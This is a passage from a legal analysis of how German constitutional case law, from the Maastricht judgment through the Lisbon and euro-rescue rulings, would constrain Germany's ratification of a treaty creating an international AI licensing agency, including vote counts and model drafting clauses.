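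### A world agency and a European one

The example agency's treaty is open to all states, and it lacks most of the court's signs that a treaty falls under Article 23. The EU treaties do not provide for such an agency, its members would include countries such as the United States and China, and its founders would not be trying to get around a deadlock in the EU. The agency would work in a field where the EU already has detailed legislation, the AI Act of 2024, and the EU might want to join, but that is probably not enough to bring the treaty under Article 23. Article 24 should therefore apply, and an ordinary majority should be enough.

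The drafting could still change this. The treaty could, for example, make the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, the agency's inspectorate for Europe. The court expressly named the lending of EU institutions to a new organisation as a sign of a close tie to the EU. If the treaty also took its definitions from the AI Act and made parts of that act depend on the treaty's entry into force, a complainant would have a serious argument that Article 23 applies.

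A European agency would be a much clearer case. If the Commission proposed licences for large training runs, the Council rejected them, and some member states then agreed on a separate treaty open only to EU members, that treaty would closely resemble the patent agreement. Licensing would displace German administrative authorities, and if appeals went only to the agency's own tribunal, German courts would lose jurisdiction too. The treaty would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

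Licences under ordinary EU legislation would avoid the vote, as long as the EU treaties already gave the EU the necessary powers. Germany would then implement the rules, as it was doing for the AI Act in July 2026, when the implementing statute came before the Bundesrat. *Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (Landesregierung Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, 2026) records that Mecklenburg-Vorpommern voted against sending the statute to mediation.

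### Counting the votes in 2026

The Bundestag has 630 members, so a two-thirds majority is 420. The encyclopedia article *Bundestag* lists 208 seats for the governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and 120 for their partners, the Social Democrats (SPD). The opposition parties are the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) with 150 seats, the Greens with 85 and the Left with 64. Three members belong to no group.

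| Parties voting in favour | Seats | Compared with 420 |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU and SPD | 328 | 92 short |
| CDU/CSU, SPD and Left | 392 | 28 short |
| CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens | 413 | 7 short |
| CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens and Left | 477 | 57 over |
| CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD | 478 | 58 over |

The coalition could pass an Article 24 statute alone, since 316 votes are a majority even with every member present. Under Article 23 it would need votes from the AfD or the Left, because the coalition, the Greens and all three unattached members together have only 416 votes. The CDU resolved in 2018 not to form coalitions or similar alliances with either party. Voting together once on a treaty would not form a coalition, but the Left would know that its votes were indispensable and could ask for something in return.

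The 16 state governments share 69 votes in the Bundesrat, and a two-thirds majority requires 46. Each state must cast its votes as a block, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. State coalitions usually abstain when their parties disagree. The Greens are in coalition governments in Baden-Württemberg, North Rhine-Westphalia, Lower Saxony, Schleswig-Holstein, Hamburg and Bremen, which together have 28 votes. If those states abstained, only 41 votes would remain, so in practice the Greens have a veto. The AfD has too few votes for a veto. It has led a state government only since 8 December 2026, when Ulrich Siegmund took office in Saxony-Anhalt (Deutschlandfunk, *AfD-Politiker Siegmund vereidigt*, 2026), and that state has four votes.

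The Bundesrat has much less power under Article 24, unless the statute needs its consent for some other reason. It can object, but the Bundestag can override the objection with a majority of all its members, as the handbook of the Bundestag (2026) explains. If two thirds of the Bundesrat objected, an override would need the votes of two thirds of the Bundestag members present and at least 316 votes, a majority of all members.

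All three versions of the example agency could therefore probably pass with the coalition's votes alone, as long as the agency is a worldwide body with no close ties to the EU. If it were a European body, version C would need 420 votes in the Bundestag and 46 in the Bundesrat, and so would version B if its inspectors could enter on their own authority. In that case, the Bundestag should hold a recorded vote so that there is a record of how many members were present.

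## Defining the mandate and justifying independence: the Maastricht and Banking Union judgments

A treaty that the Bundestag approves with the right majority can still fail because of what it leaves open. The Maastricht judgment of 12 October 1993 is about how precisely a treaty must describe the powers of the body it creates. The Banking Union judgment of 30 July 2019 is about how far experts may use such powers without instructions from anyone voters can remove. An AI agency with a scientific staff and a fast-changing subject would raise both problems.

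### Brunner's complaint

Twelve states signed the Maastricht Treaty in February 1992. It founded the European Union, gave the European Community new tasks in fields such as education, health and consumer protection, and laid out three stages towards a single currency. In December the Bundestag approved it with 543 of 568 votes and the Bundesrat approved it unanimously, so there were no grounds for objecting to the size of the majority.

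Manfred Brunner, a liberal politician and former senior official at the European Commission, lodged a constitutional complaint, as did four German Green members of the European Parliament, acting as ordinary citizens. The Greens argued that the treaty cut so deeply into the protected core of the constitution that only a referendum could approve it. The court found their complaint inadmissible because the Basic Law gives individuals no right to such a vote.

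Brunner raised many objections, including to the loss of the Deutsche Mark, but the court admitted only his claim under Article 38, the right to vote. Citing estimates by two members of the Commission, he said that Community law already determined almost 80 per cent of economic regulation and had prompted nearly half of all German statutes. He argued that the treaty would take still more power from the Bundestag, and that the other governments could outvote Germany on many subjects. Article F(3), under which the Union "shall provide itself with the means necessary to attain its objectives", especially worried him because he read it as allowing the Union to take any power it wanted.

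The Federal President waited for the ruling before ratifying, so the other member states had to wait too. According to Arnold's *The Treaty on European Union and German Constitutional Law*, Germany was the last country to ratify, and the treaty entered into force on 1 November 1993, less than three weeks after the judgment.

### From the right to vote to a foreseeable mandate

Article 38 does not mention treaties, so the court relied on the purpose of elections, which is to give state power legitimacy and let voters influence how the state uses it. The constitution permits some loss of this influence, since it expressly allows transfers of sovereign powers. A transfer violates Article 38 only if it takes so much influence away from voters that it damages the democratic core protected by Article 79(3).

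Arnold notes that the court could examine the treaty only against this one right, because that was all Brunner's complaint allowed. In practice this restricted the judges very little, since they read most of the principle of democracy into it. Their argument in the Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 89, 155*, as the Maastricht judgment appears in the official reports, goes roughly like this:

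1. Anyone who exercises public authority over Germans must be able to trace it back to the people and must answer to them for it.
2. An international body cannot do this in the same way as a national government, because the Bundestag loses influence as soon as Germany joins.
3. For now, the link to voters therefore runs mainly through the national parliaments, which approve the treaty and hold their own ministers to account. The European Parliament supports this link but does not replace it.
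4. A parliament can answer to voters for a transfer only if it could foresee what it was handing over.
5. The treaty must therefore define the body's powers in a foreseeable way. The body may not extend them itself, and any substantial change needs a new act of approval.

The court did not consider it undemocratic for Germany to be outvoted. If every decision had to be unanimous, it said, one state's will would always prevail over the community's, and no democratic state could take part in integration that allowed majority decisions. An AI agency could therefore decide by majority, as long as the Bundestag knew what the majority could decide.

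Foreseeability matters because the act of approval may be the Bundestag's only vote on the body's powers. If the act leaves their extent unclear, the body can later claim tasks that the act did not name. The court equated such an act with a blanket authorisation, which Article 38 forbids. But it did not demand the precision of an ordinary statute, because Germany has to negotiate a treaty's text with other states.

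These requirements also apply beyond Europe. When the court required a foreseeable mandate, it cited its earlier decisions on Eurocontrol and the American missiles, both of which concerned Article 24. A worldwide AI agency might not need the two-thirds majority required by Article 23, but it would still need a clearly defined mandate.

### Why the treaty survived

The judges agreed with Brunner that the Union must not have the power to decide its own powers, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. But they did not think Article F(3) granted it. They read the clause as a statement of the member states' political intent to give the Union sufficient means, using the proper procedure each time. Elsewhere the treaty limited the institutions to powers that the states had conferred one by one. A clause that confers a power specifies which institution may use it and how that institution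 decides, and Article F(3) specified neither. The German government, the Bundestag and the Commission's chief lawyer agreed with this reading.

The court then made its approval depend on that reading. If European institutions ever used Article F(3) to give themselves new powers, their acts would not be binding in Germany, and the court reserved the right to check. It also warned the institutions against interpreting their existing powers so generously that they in effect amended the treaty. They could use an aim to help interpret a power they already had, but not to create a new one.

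Many treaties end their list of powers with a phrase such as "and all other measures necessary to achieve the purposes of this agreement". In an AI treaty, this phrase would give the agency no power if it were only a statement of intent, and if it did confer a power, it could invalidate the whole act of approval.

The single currency was a harder case, because in 1993 nobody could say when its final stage would begin or which countries would take part. The court accepted this uncertainty because the treaty set criteria for inflation, public deficits, exchange rates and interest rates. National ministers could settle the details of these criteria only unanimously, so a majority could not weaken them. The German finance minister had also promised in writing to seek parliament's backing before the final stage. Each further step therefore depended either on conditions that parliament could already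 foresee or on the German government's consent, which parliament could influence.

Helmut Schlesinger, the president of the German central bank, told the court that a currency union could ultimately work only with a political union. The judges replied that this was a political question. If he proved right, the states would have to amend the treaty, and the Bundestag would vote again. Similarly, an AI agency might discover that company reports are worthless unless it can inspect data centres. That would be a good argument for a new treaty, but it would not give the agency a right to inspect.

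### Does democracy need a single people?

The most common criticism of the judgment concerns its third step, the priority of national parliaments. The court said that states need important tasks of their own so that each people can give legal expression to what unites it, "relatively homogeneously", in spirit, society and politics. In the best-known criticism, from 1995, the European law scholar Joseph Weiler objected that this ties democracy to a people with a common culture and descent, although citizens can share political institutions without sharing either, and can belong to more than one political community. The court's position is also somewhat circular. It makes a stronger European parliament depend on Europe's nations growing together, but they are unlikely to grow together politically until they share a parliament with enough power to be worth arguing about.

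The judgment's defenders reply that it does not require common descent. The conditions the court listed for democracy were free debate between social forces, decisions that the public can see and understand, and citizens' ability to deal with the authorities in their own language. The court added that these could develop over time within the Union. The source it cited for the word "homogeneous" was Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist of the 1920s who worried mainly about class divisions.

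The defenders seem to have the better reading of the text, but the critics are right about its effect. The court never said how much European public debate would be enough, so the national parliaments keep their priority for as long as the judges think they should. The dispute hardly matters for a worldwide AI agency, because it would probably have no elected assembly and its members would include states without free elections. Even someone who believes in a European people would have to look to the Bundestag for the agency's legitimacy in Germany.

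### The exception for central banks

The Maastricht Treaty's provisions on the European Central Bank did not fit the court's argument at all. The bank was to take no instructions from governments or European institutions. The court admitted that this almost completely removed the influence of the Bundestag and the voters over an essential area of policy.

The court accepted the bank's independence for two reasons. First, the Bundestag and Bundesrat had amended Article 88 of the Basic Law in 1992 specifically to allow the transfer of monetary policy to an independent European bank committed to stable prices. Second, there was evidence from Germany's own central bank that independence worked, and researchers supported it. Politicians who depend on the money supply and need short-term approval are more likely to let the currency lose value.

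The court said expressly that the exception could not be transferred to other fields, so an AI agency needs its own justification. A similar argument could be made for AI, because a government might license a dangerous training run to help a national company win a race, much as it might print money before an election. But the Basic Law has no article on independent AI regulators, and nobody has decades of experience with one.

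### Independent experts and the Banking Union

The court had to consider independence outside monetary policy after the EU centralised much of its banking supervision in 2013 and 2014. The European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area, and a new Single Resolution Board became responsible for winding up large banks that failed. Matussek (2019), in *German Judges Reopen Old Wounds Over Scope of ECB Powers*, reports that the central bank supervised 118 banks, 21 of them German, while the German regulator, BaFin, still supervised about 1,400 lenders. Six people, several of them professors, complained that the EU had exceeded its powers and that the German government and Bundestag should not have gone along with it.

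The complaints failed in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 July 2019* (2019). The court had no fundamental objection to independent agencies, but said that creating them "remains precarious in light of the principle of democracy".

German voters normally influence a ministry through a chain of accountability. They elect the Bundestag, the Bundestag passes laws and chooses the chancellor, and ministers instruct their officials. An authority that takes no instructions breaks this chain. The court calls such a break a "drop in influence" and considers the combined effect of several such drops. The Resolution Board and the national authorities working within the new system were both independent, so the Finance Ministry could still instruct BaFin on some matters but not on others. Vague legal terms weakened the chain further because they left officials more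 room to interpret the law.

Every reduction in influence needs a specific justification. For banking supervision, the court accepted that independence makes supervisors more effective and protects them from pressure by politicians and banks. For the Board, it also considered expertise and speed, since the Board may have to wind up a bank between the close of trading in New York on Friday and the opening in Asia on Monday. But the court has held since 1959 that some tasks are so politically important that they must stay with the government, and it still decides case by case which ones.

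An AI agency could give similar reasons for its independence. It would need rare technical knowledge, and a handful of rich companies would have a strong incentive to lobby it. These reasons support letting the agency decide independently whether a particular training run meets agreed safety conditions. They are much weaker for letting it decide whether companies may try to build AI that surpasses humans, which is a political choice that states should make in the treaty itself.

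### What has to make up for the lost influence

Besides a good reason for independence, the Federal Constitutional Court required safeguards that restore some democratic control, and it found several in the banking rules.

Elected institutions took part in choosing the Board's full-time members, whom the Commission proposed, the European Parliament approved and the Council appointed. Banks could ask an internal panel to review a supervisory decision and could then go to the EU's courts. National courts provided protection under national law when supervisors wanted to enter business premises.

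The central bank also had to send its annual report on supervision to the national parliaments, which could put written questions to it and invite a member of its supervisory board to a discussion. The judges said that reporting duties could not by themselves compensate for the loss of influence, but helped legislators judge whether the system worked and whether to change it.

That ability to change the system was decisive. Someone with democratic responsibility must have "the final say" and be able to abolish the agency or amend its legal basis. In the EU, the Council and the European Parliament can do this by passing new legislation, and the Bundestag can influence how the German government votes in the Council.

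A worldwide treaty has no such legislature. Its members usually have to negotiate an amendment and then each ratify it, which can take years, and Germany could not force the others to agree. The judgment concerned EU bodies, but it derived the need for a minimum of democratic control from the protected core of the Basic Law, so the court would be unlikely to accept less for a world agency. The treaty could provide for a regular review conference, or the agency's licensing power could expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the members renewed it. A right to withdraw would also help, since the court stressed in 1993 that Germany could ultimately end its membership of the Union. The court has not decided whether such a right would be enough for an agency that Germany cannot reform from within.

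A precise mandate also mattered in 2019. EU law allowed the Council to give the central bank only "specific tasks" in banking supervision, and the court upheld the rules on the understanding that they did no more than that. Transferring the whole field would have exceeded the bank's mandate. Similarly, the court upheld the Board's powers because the legislation listed its tasks, settled the fundamental questions itself and allowed fines only in narrowly defined cases.

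### Two ways to write a licensing clause

A treaty could give the example agency its licensing power in very different terms:

- **A threshold clause:** "No one may begin a training run of more than 10^26 operations without a licence from the agency. The agency shall grant the licence if the applicant meets the safety conditions in Annex 1. The members may move the threshold by a two-thirds vote, but not below 10^25 or above 10^27."
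- **A danger clause:** "The agency shall take the measures necessary to regulate dangerous AI."

The Bundestag can see from the threshold clause who will need a licence, what the agency may decide and how far the rule can change. Other members could outvote Germany and lower the threshold to 10^25, which would bring many more companies under the agency's control. But the Bundestag will have accepted that possibility in advance. Raising the threshold creates fewer problems for democracy, because it frees companies from the agency's control.

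The danger clause would let the agency license training runs, ban open publication of models, close data centres or restrict research, as it considered necessary. The agency would also decide what counts as dangerous, and therefore how far its own authority extends. The clause describes an aim and leaves the means open, which is what the Maastricht judgment rules out. Safeguards would not solve this problem, because a tribunal cannot easily find that an agency has exceeded a mandate with no recognisable limits.

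An AI agency's mandate can include the word "dangerous", because an agency may have some discretion in applying its mandate. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the central bank's broad discretion in banking supervision because specific safeguards, such as access to the courts and duties to report, compensated for the loss of influence. With similar safeguards, an AI agency could probably refuse a licence if a run above the threshold posed "a serious danger of enabling mass-casualty attacks", as long as it gave reasons and a court could review them.

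Many AI researchers would object that a numerical range soon goes out of date. Developers learn to get more out of the same computation, so a run of 10^24 operations may one day produce a model as dangerous as those the treaty was meant to cover. The agreement on monetary union suggests a solution. The treaty could allow members to go below the range only if the German government consents, and the act of approval could require a Bundestag vote before the government does so. In the Banking Union judgment, the court said that the legislature may have to write such precautions into its own statute when a treaty can develop in this way.

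This works only if Germany's consent is really necessary, through either a veto or a right not to apply the new threshold. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes neither a fixed range nor a German vote. But giving every member a veto could prevent the quick changes they want. A wide range with majority voting inside it is probably the better compromise, even if the Bundestag has to accept considerable uncertainty at the start.

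Version A of the example agency needs little more than a clear list of the information it may collect. Version B needs defined inspection powers and, if inspectors can enter on their own authority, access to a court. Version C could meet both judgments if it had the threshold clause, independent judicial review, reports to parliaments and a realistic way to change or end its mandate. With the danger clause, it would probably fail.

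## Leaving parliament enough to decide: the Lisbon judgment

A treaty can define an international body's powers precisely and still transfer so many of them that voting for the Bundestag hardly matters. In 1993 the court said little more than that the Bundestag must keep tasks of substantial weight. It became more specific when it reviewed the Lisbon Treaty, which the 27 EU governments signed in December 2007. The treaty kept most of a planned European constitution that French and Dutch voters had rejected in 2005. It extended the EU's powers in fields including criminal law, trade and defence, and let the governments change some rules later without ratifying a new treaty.

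Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, lodged a constitutional complaint, as did several dozen members from the Left party and a few others. The Left's parliamentary group also brought a dispute between state organs. In its judgment of 30 June, the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) upheld the act approving the treaty but struck down part of an accompanying statute on the rights of the Bundestag and Bundesrat. It barred Germany from completing ratification until parliament had replaced that part. All eight judges agreed on the result, though one disagreed with the reasoning.

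### Why the treaty survived

The court asked whether the Bundestag would still have responsibilities "of substantial political importance", or whether the German government, which answers to parliament, could decisively influence decisions in Brussels. The judges said the test was whether Germany kept substantial room to act in the central areas of legislation and of people's lives. They said the share of German law that came from Europe did not matter, although the complainant in the Maastricht case had relied on estimates of it.

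The treaty passed this test because the EU remained an association of sovereign states. All its powers came from the member states, which could amend its treaties, and any of them could leave. The court added that Germany could not join a European federal state under the present Basic Law, and that the German people would have to decide on that step themselves.

Several provisions survived only because the judges read them narrowly. One allows the EU to set minimum rules on crimes and punishments where these are "essential" to enforcing another EU policy. The court thought this power could become limitless and would be unconstitutional if taken at face value. It therefore read "essential" to mean that a serious gap in enforcement demonstrably exists and that only the threat of punishment can close it. Gauweiler lost on the treaty but recovered half his expenses, partly because the court had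 approved it only on conditions like this one.

### The five sensitive fields

The court named five kinds of decision as "particularly sensitive for the ability of a constitutional state to democratically shape itself":

- **Criminal law.** A society's choice of what to punish, and how severely, expresses its values and history. The EU may harmonise criminal law only for specific cross-border situations and under restrictive conditions.
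- **The use of force.** This covers the police at home and the armed forces abroad. The Bundeswehr, Germany's military, is a "parliamentary army", so the Bundestag has to approve each deployment in which armed conflict is likely.
- **Taxes and spending.** The Bundestag must decide on the total burden on citizens and on essential expenditure, a limit that became important in the later cases on the euro rescue.
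- **Social conditions.** German legislators must take the essential decisions on social policy. In particular, securing a minimum livelihood must remain primarily a national task, although the EU may coordinate national systems and gradually bring them closer together.
- **Culture.** This includes schools, family law, language, parts of media regulation and the status of churches.

The court chose these fields because it thought they depended most on public debate. Voters can control a decision only if parties and the media present them with alternatives they understand, and the judges found that such debate still took place mostly within each country and in its own language.

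### Restraint, with a few firm prohibitions

The court said expressly that democracy does not require any "pre-determined number or certain types of sovereign rights" to stay with the state, and that integration may reach into a state's traditional core tasks. In the sensitive fields, powers should be transferred only "where the coordination of cross-border situations is factually required". So a treaty may transfer powers over criminal law, for example, but only as far as a cross-border reason justifies.

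The summary the court published the same day is a little stricter. If a transfer in these fields "is permitted at all, a narrow interpretation is required", according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009). The words "at all" suggest that some transfers are forbidden, and the judgment does contain a few firm prohibitions. The Bundestag's approval of military deployments is "not open to integration". The rule against punishment without personal guilt belongs to Germany's constitutional identity, so no European criminal law may override it. The Bundestag must also keep overall responsibility for the budget.

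Practice since then also fits the milder reading. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which the treaty provided for, began work in 2021. It investigates fraud against the EU budget and brings charges in German courts, even though criminal law is the first field on the list. The court has never struck down an act of approval for touching one of the five fields.

### Objections to the list

The Basic Law contains no such list. Article 79(3) protects democracy and the social state but does not mention schools, family law or the media. Halberstam and Möllers, in *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"*, dismiss the court's approach as an "unnecessary theory of necessary state functions".

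In *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, Schönberger accuses the court of misusing Article 79(3). The provision was meant to prevent a repetition of 1933, when Hitler turned a democracy into a dictatorship while keeping an appearance of legality. The distribution of powers between Berlin and Brussels is a serious question, he argues, but hardly a comparable danger. He also finds the reasoning at odds with the result, because the judges described a deep democratic deficit in the EU and then approved the largest extension of its powers since Maastricht. If they meant what they wrote, he says, they should have rejected the treaty.

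His third complaint is that the court had become "hermetically closed to any further evolution" of the EU. In 1993 the court expected the European Parliament to become more important as a source of legitimacy. In 2009 it held that the Parliament could not supply the missing legitimacy, because a vote in a small country can carry about twelve times the weight of a vote in a large one. Halberstam and Möllers point out that Germany's Bundesrat does not represent voters equally either.

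Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the court, set out the best-known defence of its approach in 1995. In his view, a democracy needs not only a parliament but also parties, associations and media that sustain a common debate among voters, and these hardly existed at the European level. When a power moves to Brussels, national voters therefore lose influence that European voters do not gain. Grimm later read the Lisbon judgment as a defence of sovereign statehood against the Union becoming a state.

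Grimm's argument is a good reason for some limit, and it answers much of Schönberger's second complaint. A court can think that the EU has too little democratic legitimacy to be a state and still find that it has enough for the powers in this treaty. But the argument does not explain why the limit should cover these five fields. Monetary policy affects people's lives at least as much as family law, and Germany had transferred it completely. The court seems to have listed much of what the member states still controlled in 2009 and then explained why it was important.

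The fear that integration would freeze has proved exaggerated. In *Breaking with Lisbon*, Knecht (2025) finds a friendlier approach in a ruling of February 2024, in which the court let Germany ratify an EU rule excluding parties with less than 2 per cent of the vote from the European Parliament. The judges now treated that parliament as directly representing the EU's citizens. German institutions have a duty to watch over how the EU develops, known as responsibility for integration, and the judges read it as also including a duty to help EU institutions work. But Knecht notes that the standards of review have hardly changed, so the list still applies.

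### Would a European army pass?

The list's most definite prohibition concerns soldiers, and a debate in 2026 has tested its scope. In September the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, dropped a planned expert group on European defence hours before its launch (Höller, *EU abruptly shelves Kallas-led defense panel after pushback from Berlin, Paris, Rome*, 2026). The group was only meant to develop ideas for closing gaps in Europe's defences faster (The Brussels Times, *EU foreign policy chief cancels new defence task force after Member States' opposition*, 2026).

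In *Verteidigungspolitische Integration am Scheideweg*, Rossa (2026) concludes from such episodes that the constitution would allow a European army but the political will is missing. In her book *Die Finalität europäischer Verteidigung*, she proposes a "dual interpretation" of the state's military monopoly on force that takes account of the Basic Law's openness to international cooperation.

Whether she is right depends on what kind of army she means. The court expressly allowed joint forces, joint general staffs and common procurement, as long as the Bundestag approves each deployment of German soldiers. An army made up of national contingents could therefore be constitutional. But the court said that Germany may not agree to a treaty amendment that would let a majority of governments send German soldiers into combat.

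A force of volunteers whom the EU recruits and pays is harder to classify. The judgment refers to "German armed forces", and such volunteers would not belong to the Bundeswehr. But the court wanted parliament to decide because a deployment endangers soldiers and others and can have far-reaching consequences, which would be equally true of a European force. The argument for allowing such a force is therefore weaker, though not hopeless.

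An alliance can also put the Bundestag under pressure without taking away its vote. Von Rochow (2026), in *Die Reichweite der europäischen Beistandspflicht*, asks what happens if Germany owes an attacked ally assistance and the Bundestag refuses. The court has not had to decide this for the EU. In 2009 it avoided the conflict by pointing out that the treaty's duty of assistance does not necessarily require military help. An AI treaty that provides for joint action against violators could avoid it in the same way, by letting each member choose how to contribute.

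### Powers that grow without a new treaty

The part of the judgment that matters most directly for an AI agency concerns clauses that let governments expand or change the EU's powers later. The Lisbon Treaty has several, and the court decided what Germany's representative in Brussels needs before agreeing to use each one.

| Clause | What the governments can do with it | What the German representative needs first |
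|---|---|---|
| Simplified revision | Amend the treaty's rules on internal policies, without adding powers | A statute |
| General bridging clause | Switch from unanimity to majority voting in a policy area | A statute |
| Special bridging clauses | Do the same within one field that the treaty already defines, such as parts of environmental policy | A vote of approval in the Bundestag, or a statute for family law |
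| Flexibility clause | Act to achieve one of the treaty's aims where no specific power exists | A statute |
| List of serious crimes | Add new kinds of cross-border crime | A statute |

The Bundesrat takes part in the statutes, and in the other votes where the powers of the federal states require it.

All these clauses required the governments to agree unanimously, so the German government could have blocked any change. The court did not think this was enough, because a minister who gives up a veto may not foresee which later votes Germany will lose, and the Bundestag is responsible to voters for how far Germany commits itself. The general bridging clause also gave national parliaments six months to object, but the court held that silence is not approval and that parliament may not approve such changes in advance "in reserve".

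The accompanying statute failed for this reason. It regulated how the Bundestag could object to a change but did not require the Bundestag to approve the change before the government agreed to it. In some cases, the Bundestag's right to object depended on the Bundesrat's position.

Parliament had to act quickly. FEPS's *Ruling of the German Constitutional Court on the Lisbon Reform Treaty* describes a plan to pass a new statute before the German election on 27 September and a second Irish referendum on the treaty. The Bundestag passed the Responsibility for Integration Act on 8 September, the Bundesrat followed ten days later, and Germany completed ratification on 25 September. The act largely turns the court's requirements into rules for Germany's representative in the EU's Council. Under the flexibility clause, for example, the representative must vote no unless a German statute is in force.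 The representative cannot abstain either, because abstentions do not prevent a unanimous decision.

These rules can be cumbersome. When the EU used the flexibility clause in 2013 to make the electronic edition of its official journal legally authentic, Germany had to pass a statute before it could agree. Even so, Schönberger accepts this part of the judgment, though he rejects most of the rest.

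The Lisbon Treaty's "emergency brake" lets a government halt a proposed EU law that would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. The court allowed the German minister to use it only on the Bundestag's instruction. Halberstam and Möllers found that this rule, though meant to protect national criminal law, may end up helping the EU, because the minister cannot halt the law if the Bundestag cannot agree.

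### A council that can change the licensing rules

Suppose an AI agency's council of member states wants to lower the licensing threshold below the range the Bundestag approved with the treaty. This would extend the agency's power to companies the treaty did not cover, so by the Lisbon standard Germany should agree only on the basis of a new statute.

Adding new technologies to an AI treaty most closely resembles extending the EU's list of crimes. EU governments may extend that list "on the basis of developments in crime", and the court treated each extension as a new transfer of power. An AI treaty might similarly let the agency's council extend licensing to "other technologies of comparable danger". If the council then wanted to license machines that synthesise DNA, the German representative would need a statute before agreeing. The judgment concerned Article 23, but the first Eurocontrol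 decision supports the same conclusion for Article 24.

As with the threshold, this safeguard works only if Germany has a veto or can stay outside the extension until the Bundestag approves it.

Parliamentary approval is slow, and AI may require faster decisions. German defence law offers a possible compromise. When danger is imminent, the government may deploy troops provisionally and seek the Bundestag's approval afterwards. A treaty could similarly let the council add a technology for, say, 90 days, after which the addition would lapse in any country whose parliament had not approved it. The court has not ruled on such an arrangement outside defence, but a short, clearly limited power would be much easier to justify than a permanent one.

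Germany should also keep its own seat on the council, even if the EU joins the agency. In 2009 the court insisted that the Lisbon Treaty could not force Germany out of the World Trade Organization, although the European Commission normally speaks there for all member states. Halberstam and Möllers object that this could split Europe's bargaining power, and doubt it matters much in practice.

### Which AI powers touch the list

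Most of an AI agency's work would have little to do with the five fields. Collecting reports, testing models, inspecting chips and licensing training runs are forms of economic and technical regulation, and the risks they address cross borders. An agency would come closer to the five fields if it regulated what chatbots may say about politics or how schools may use them, but safety rules for training do not require either.

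The Lisbon judgment is most likely to affect an AI agency through criminal penalties. A treaty could oblige Germany to make unlicensed training above the threshold a crime, since the dangers would cross borders. But the Bundestag should define the offence and choose the range of sentences, and German courts should try the cases. The agency should not be able to create new crimes. Nobody could go to prison without personal guilt, so a person could not be jailed for an unlicensed run that a colleague started in secret.

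Military AI also needs some care, but the list does not rule out giving the agency powers over it. A ban on certain autonomous weapons, or inspections of military data centres, would restrict what Germany may own but would not determine where its soldiers fight. Germany has accepted comparable limits and inspections for chemical weapons. But the agency could not order the Bundeswehr to destroy a data centre abroad without the Bundestag's approval.

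If the agency wanted to shut down a data centre in Germany against the operator's will in an emergency, the safest arrangement would be for the agency to issue the order and for German police to enforce it under German law. If the agency's own armed officers broke down the door, they would be exercising the state's monopoly on force, and it would be hard to show that cross-border coordination required this as long as the German police were willing to act. Switching off the chips remotely involves no violence and would probably be easier to defend, provided the treaty set narrow conditions for it.

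Versions A and B of the example agency therefore leave the Bundestag enough to decide, and so does version C if it only grants and refuses licences. Version C would enter areas on the list if it could also define crimes or send its own armed officers. Germany should agree to bring new technologies under the agency's licensing power only after the Bundestag has passed a statute.

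## Limiting financial obligations: the euro-rescue rulings

A treaty can commit so much money that the Bundestag has little left to decide, even if it keeps all its legislative powers. In the Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court listed taxing and spending among its five sensitive fields. The court worked out what that meant after 2010, when Greece could no longer borrow and Germany guaranteed loans to other euro countries.

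### Why the budget belongs to democracy

The court regards the budget as more than bookkeeping. Almost everything a state does costs money, so the yearly budget shows what the government plans to do and who will pay for it. The Bundestag uses the budget to control the government and treats the budget debate as a general debate on policy. If outsiders decided how Germany spent its money, voters could still elect a new majority, but that majority could change very little.

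The court therefore counts parliament's power over the budget as part of the right to vote under Article 38 and of the core that Article 79(3) protects. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 September 2011* (2011) sets out what follows for treaties:

- The Bundestag may not submit to a financial mechanism that could impose incalculable burdens without its prior consent.
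- Germany may not join a permanent mechanism that amounts to liability for other states' free decisions, above all if the consequences are hard to calculate.
- The Bundestag must approve each large aid measure individually and keep enough influence over how the money is used.

If Germany guaranteed all of another country's future debts, that country's parliament could borrow as much as it liked. German taxpayers might then have to repay loans that German voters had no say in.

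Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a financial guarantee can have the same effect as a transfer of sovereign powers if it causes the Bundestag to lose control of the federal budget. This is so even though a guarantee gives nobody the power to issue orders in Germany, as a transfer usually does. These limits could therefore apply even to an AI agency that only collects reports, if its members had to pay its debts.

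In 2011 the court said that voters can challenge at least those financial commitments that have an institutional link to the EU, and left open whether they can challenge others. But it worded the rules themselves to cover international treaties in general and derived them from Article 79(3), so a worldwide agency could hardly count on an exemption.

### Greece and the first rescue fund

In May 2010 the euro countries and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Greece 110 billion euros. Germany's share was about 22.4 billion, which a state-owned bank lent and the federal government guaranteed. Two weeks later, the Bundestag authorised guarantees of up to 147.6 billion euros for a temporary fund that could also help other euro countries.

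Five professors and Peter Gauweiler, who had also challenged the Lisbon Treaty, lodged constitutional complaints and lost. The two guarantees together came to about 170 billion euros, well over half of a yearly federal budget, but the court did not think this comparison decisive. It said the amount could violate the constitution only if paying it would in effect end the Bundestag's control of the budget for an appreciable time. The legislature had concluded that Germany could absorb even a total loss through higher revenue, lower spending and long-term borrowing. The judges accepted this because they did not want to replace parliament's economic forecasts with their own.

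The court was much stricter about procedure. The statute on the temporary fund only required the government to "endeavour" to reach agreement with the Bundestag's budget committee before giving a guarantee. The court held that this was constitutional only if it meant that the government had to obtain the committee's consent first, except in urgent cases. Breidthardt (2011), in *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts*, reported the court's warning against reading the ruling as a "blank cheque" for later rescue packages.

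### The cap of 190 billion euros

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) was to be the permanent replacement for the temporary fund. Its treaty provided for capital of 700 billion euros, of which the members would pay in 80 billion and owe the rest if called on. Germany's share was 190,024,800,000 euros, about 27 per cent. It would pay in about 21.7 billion and could have to pay the other 168.3 billion later, within seven days in urgent cases.

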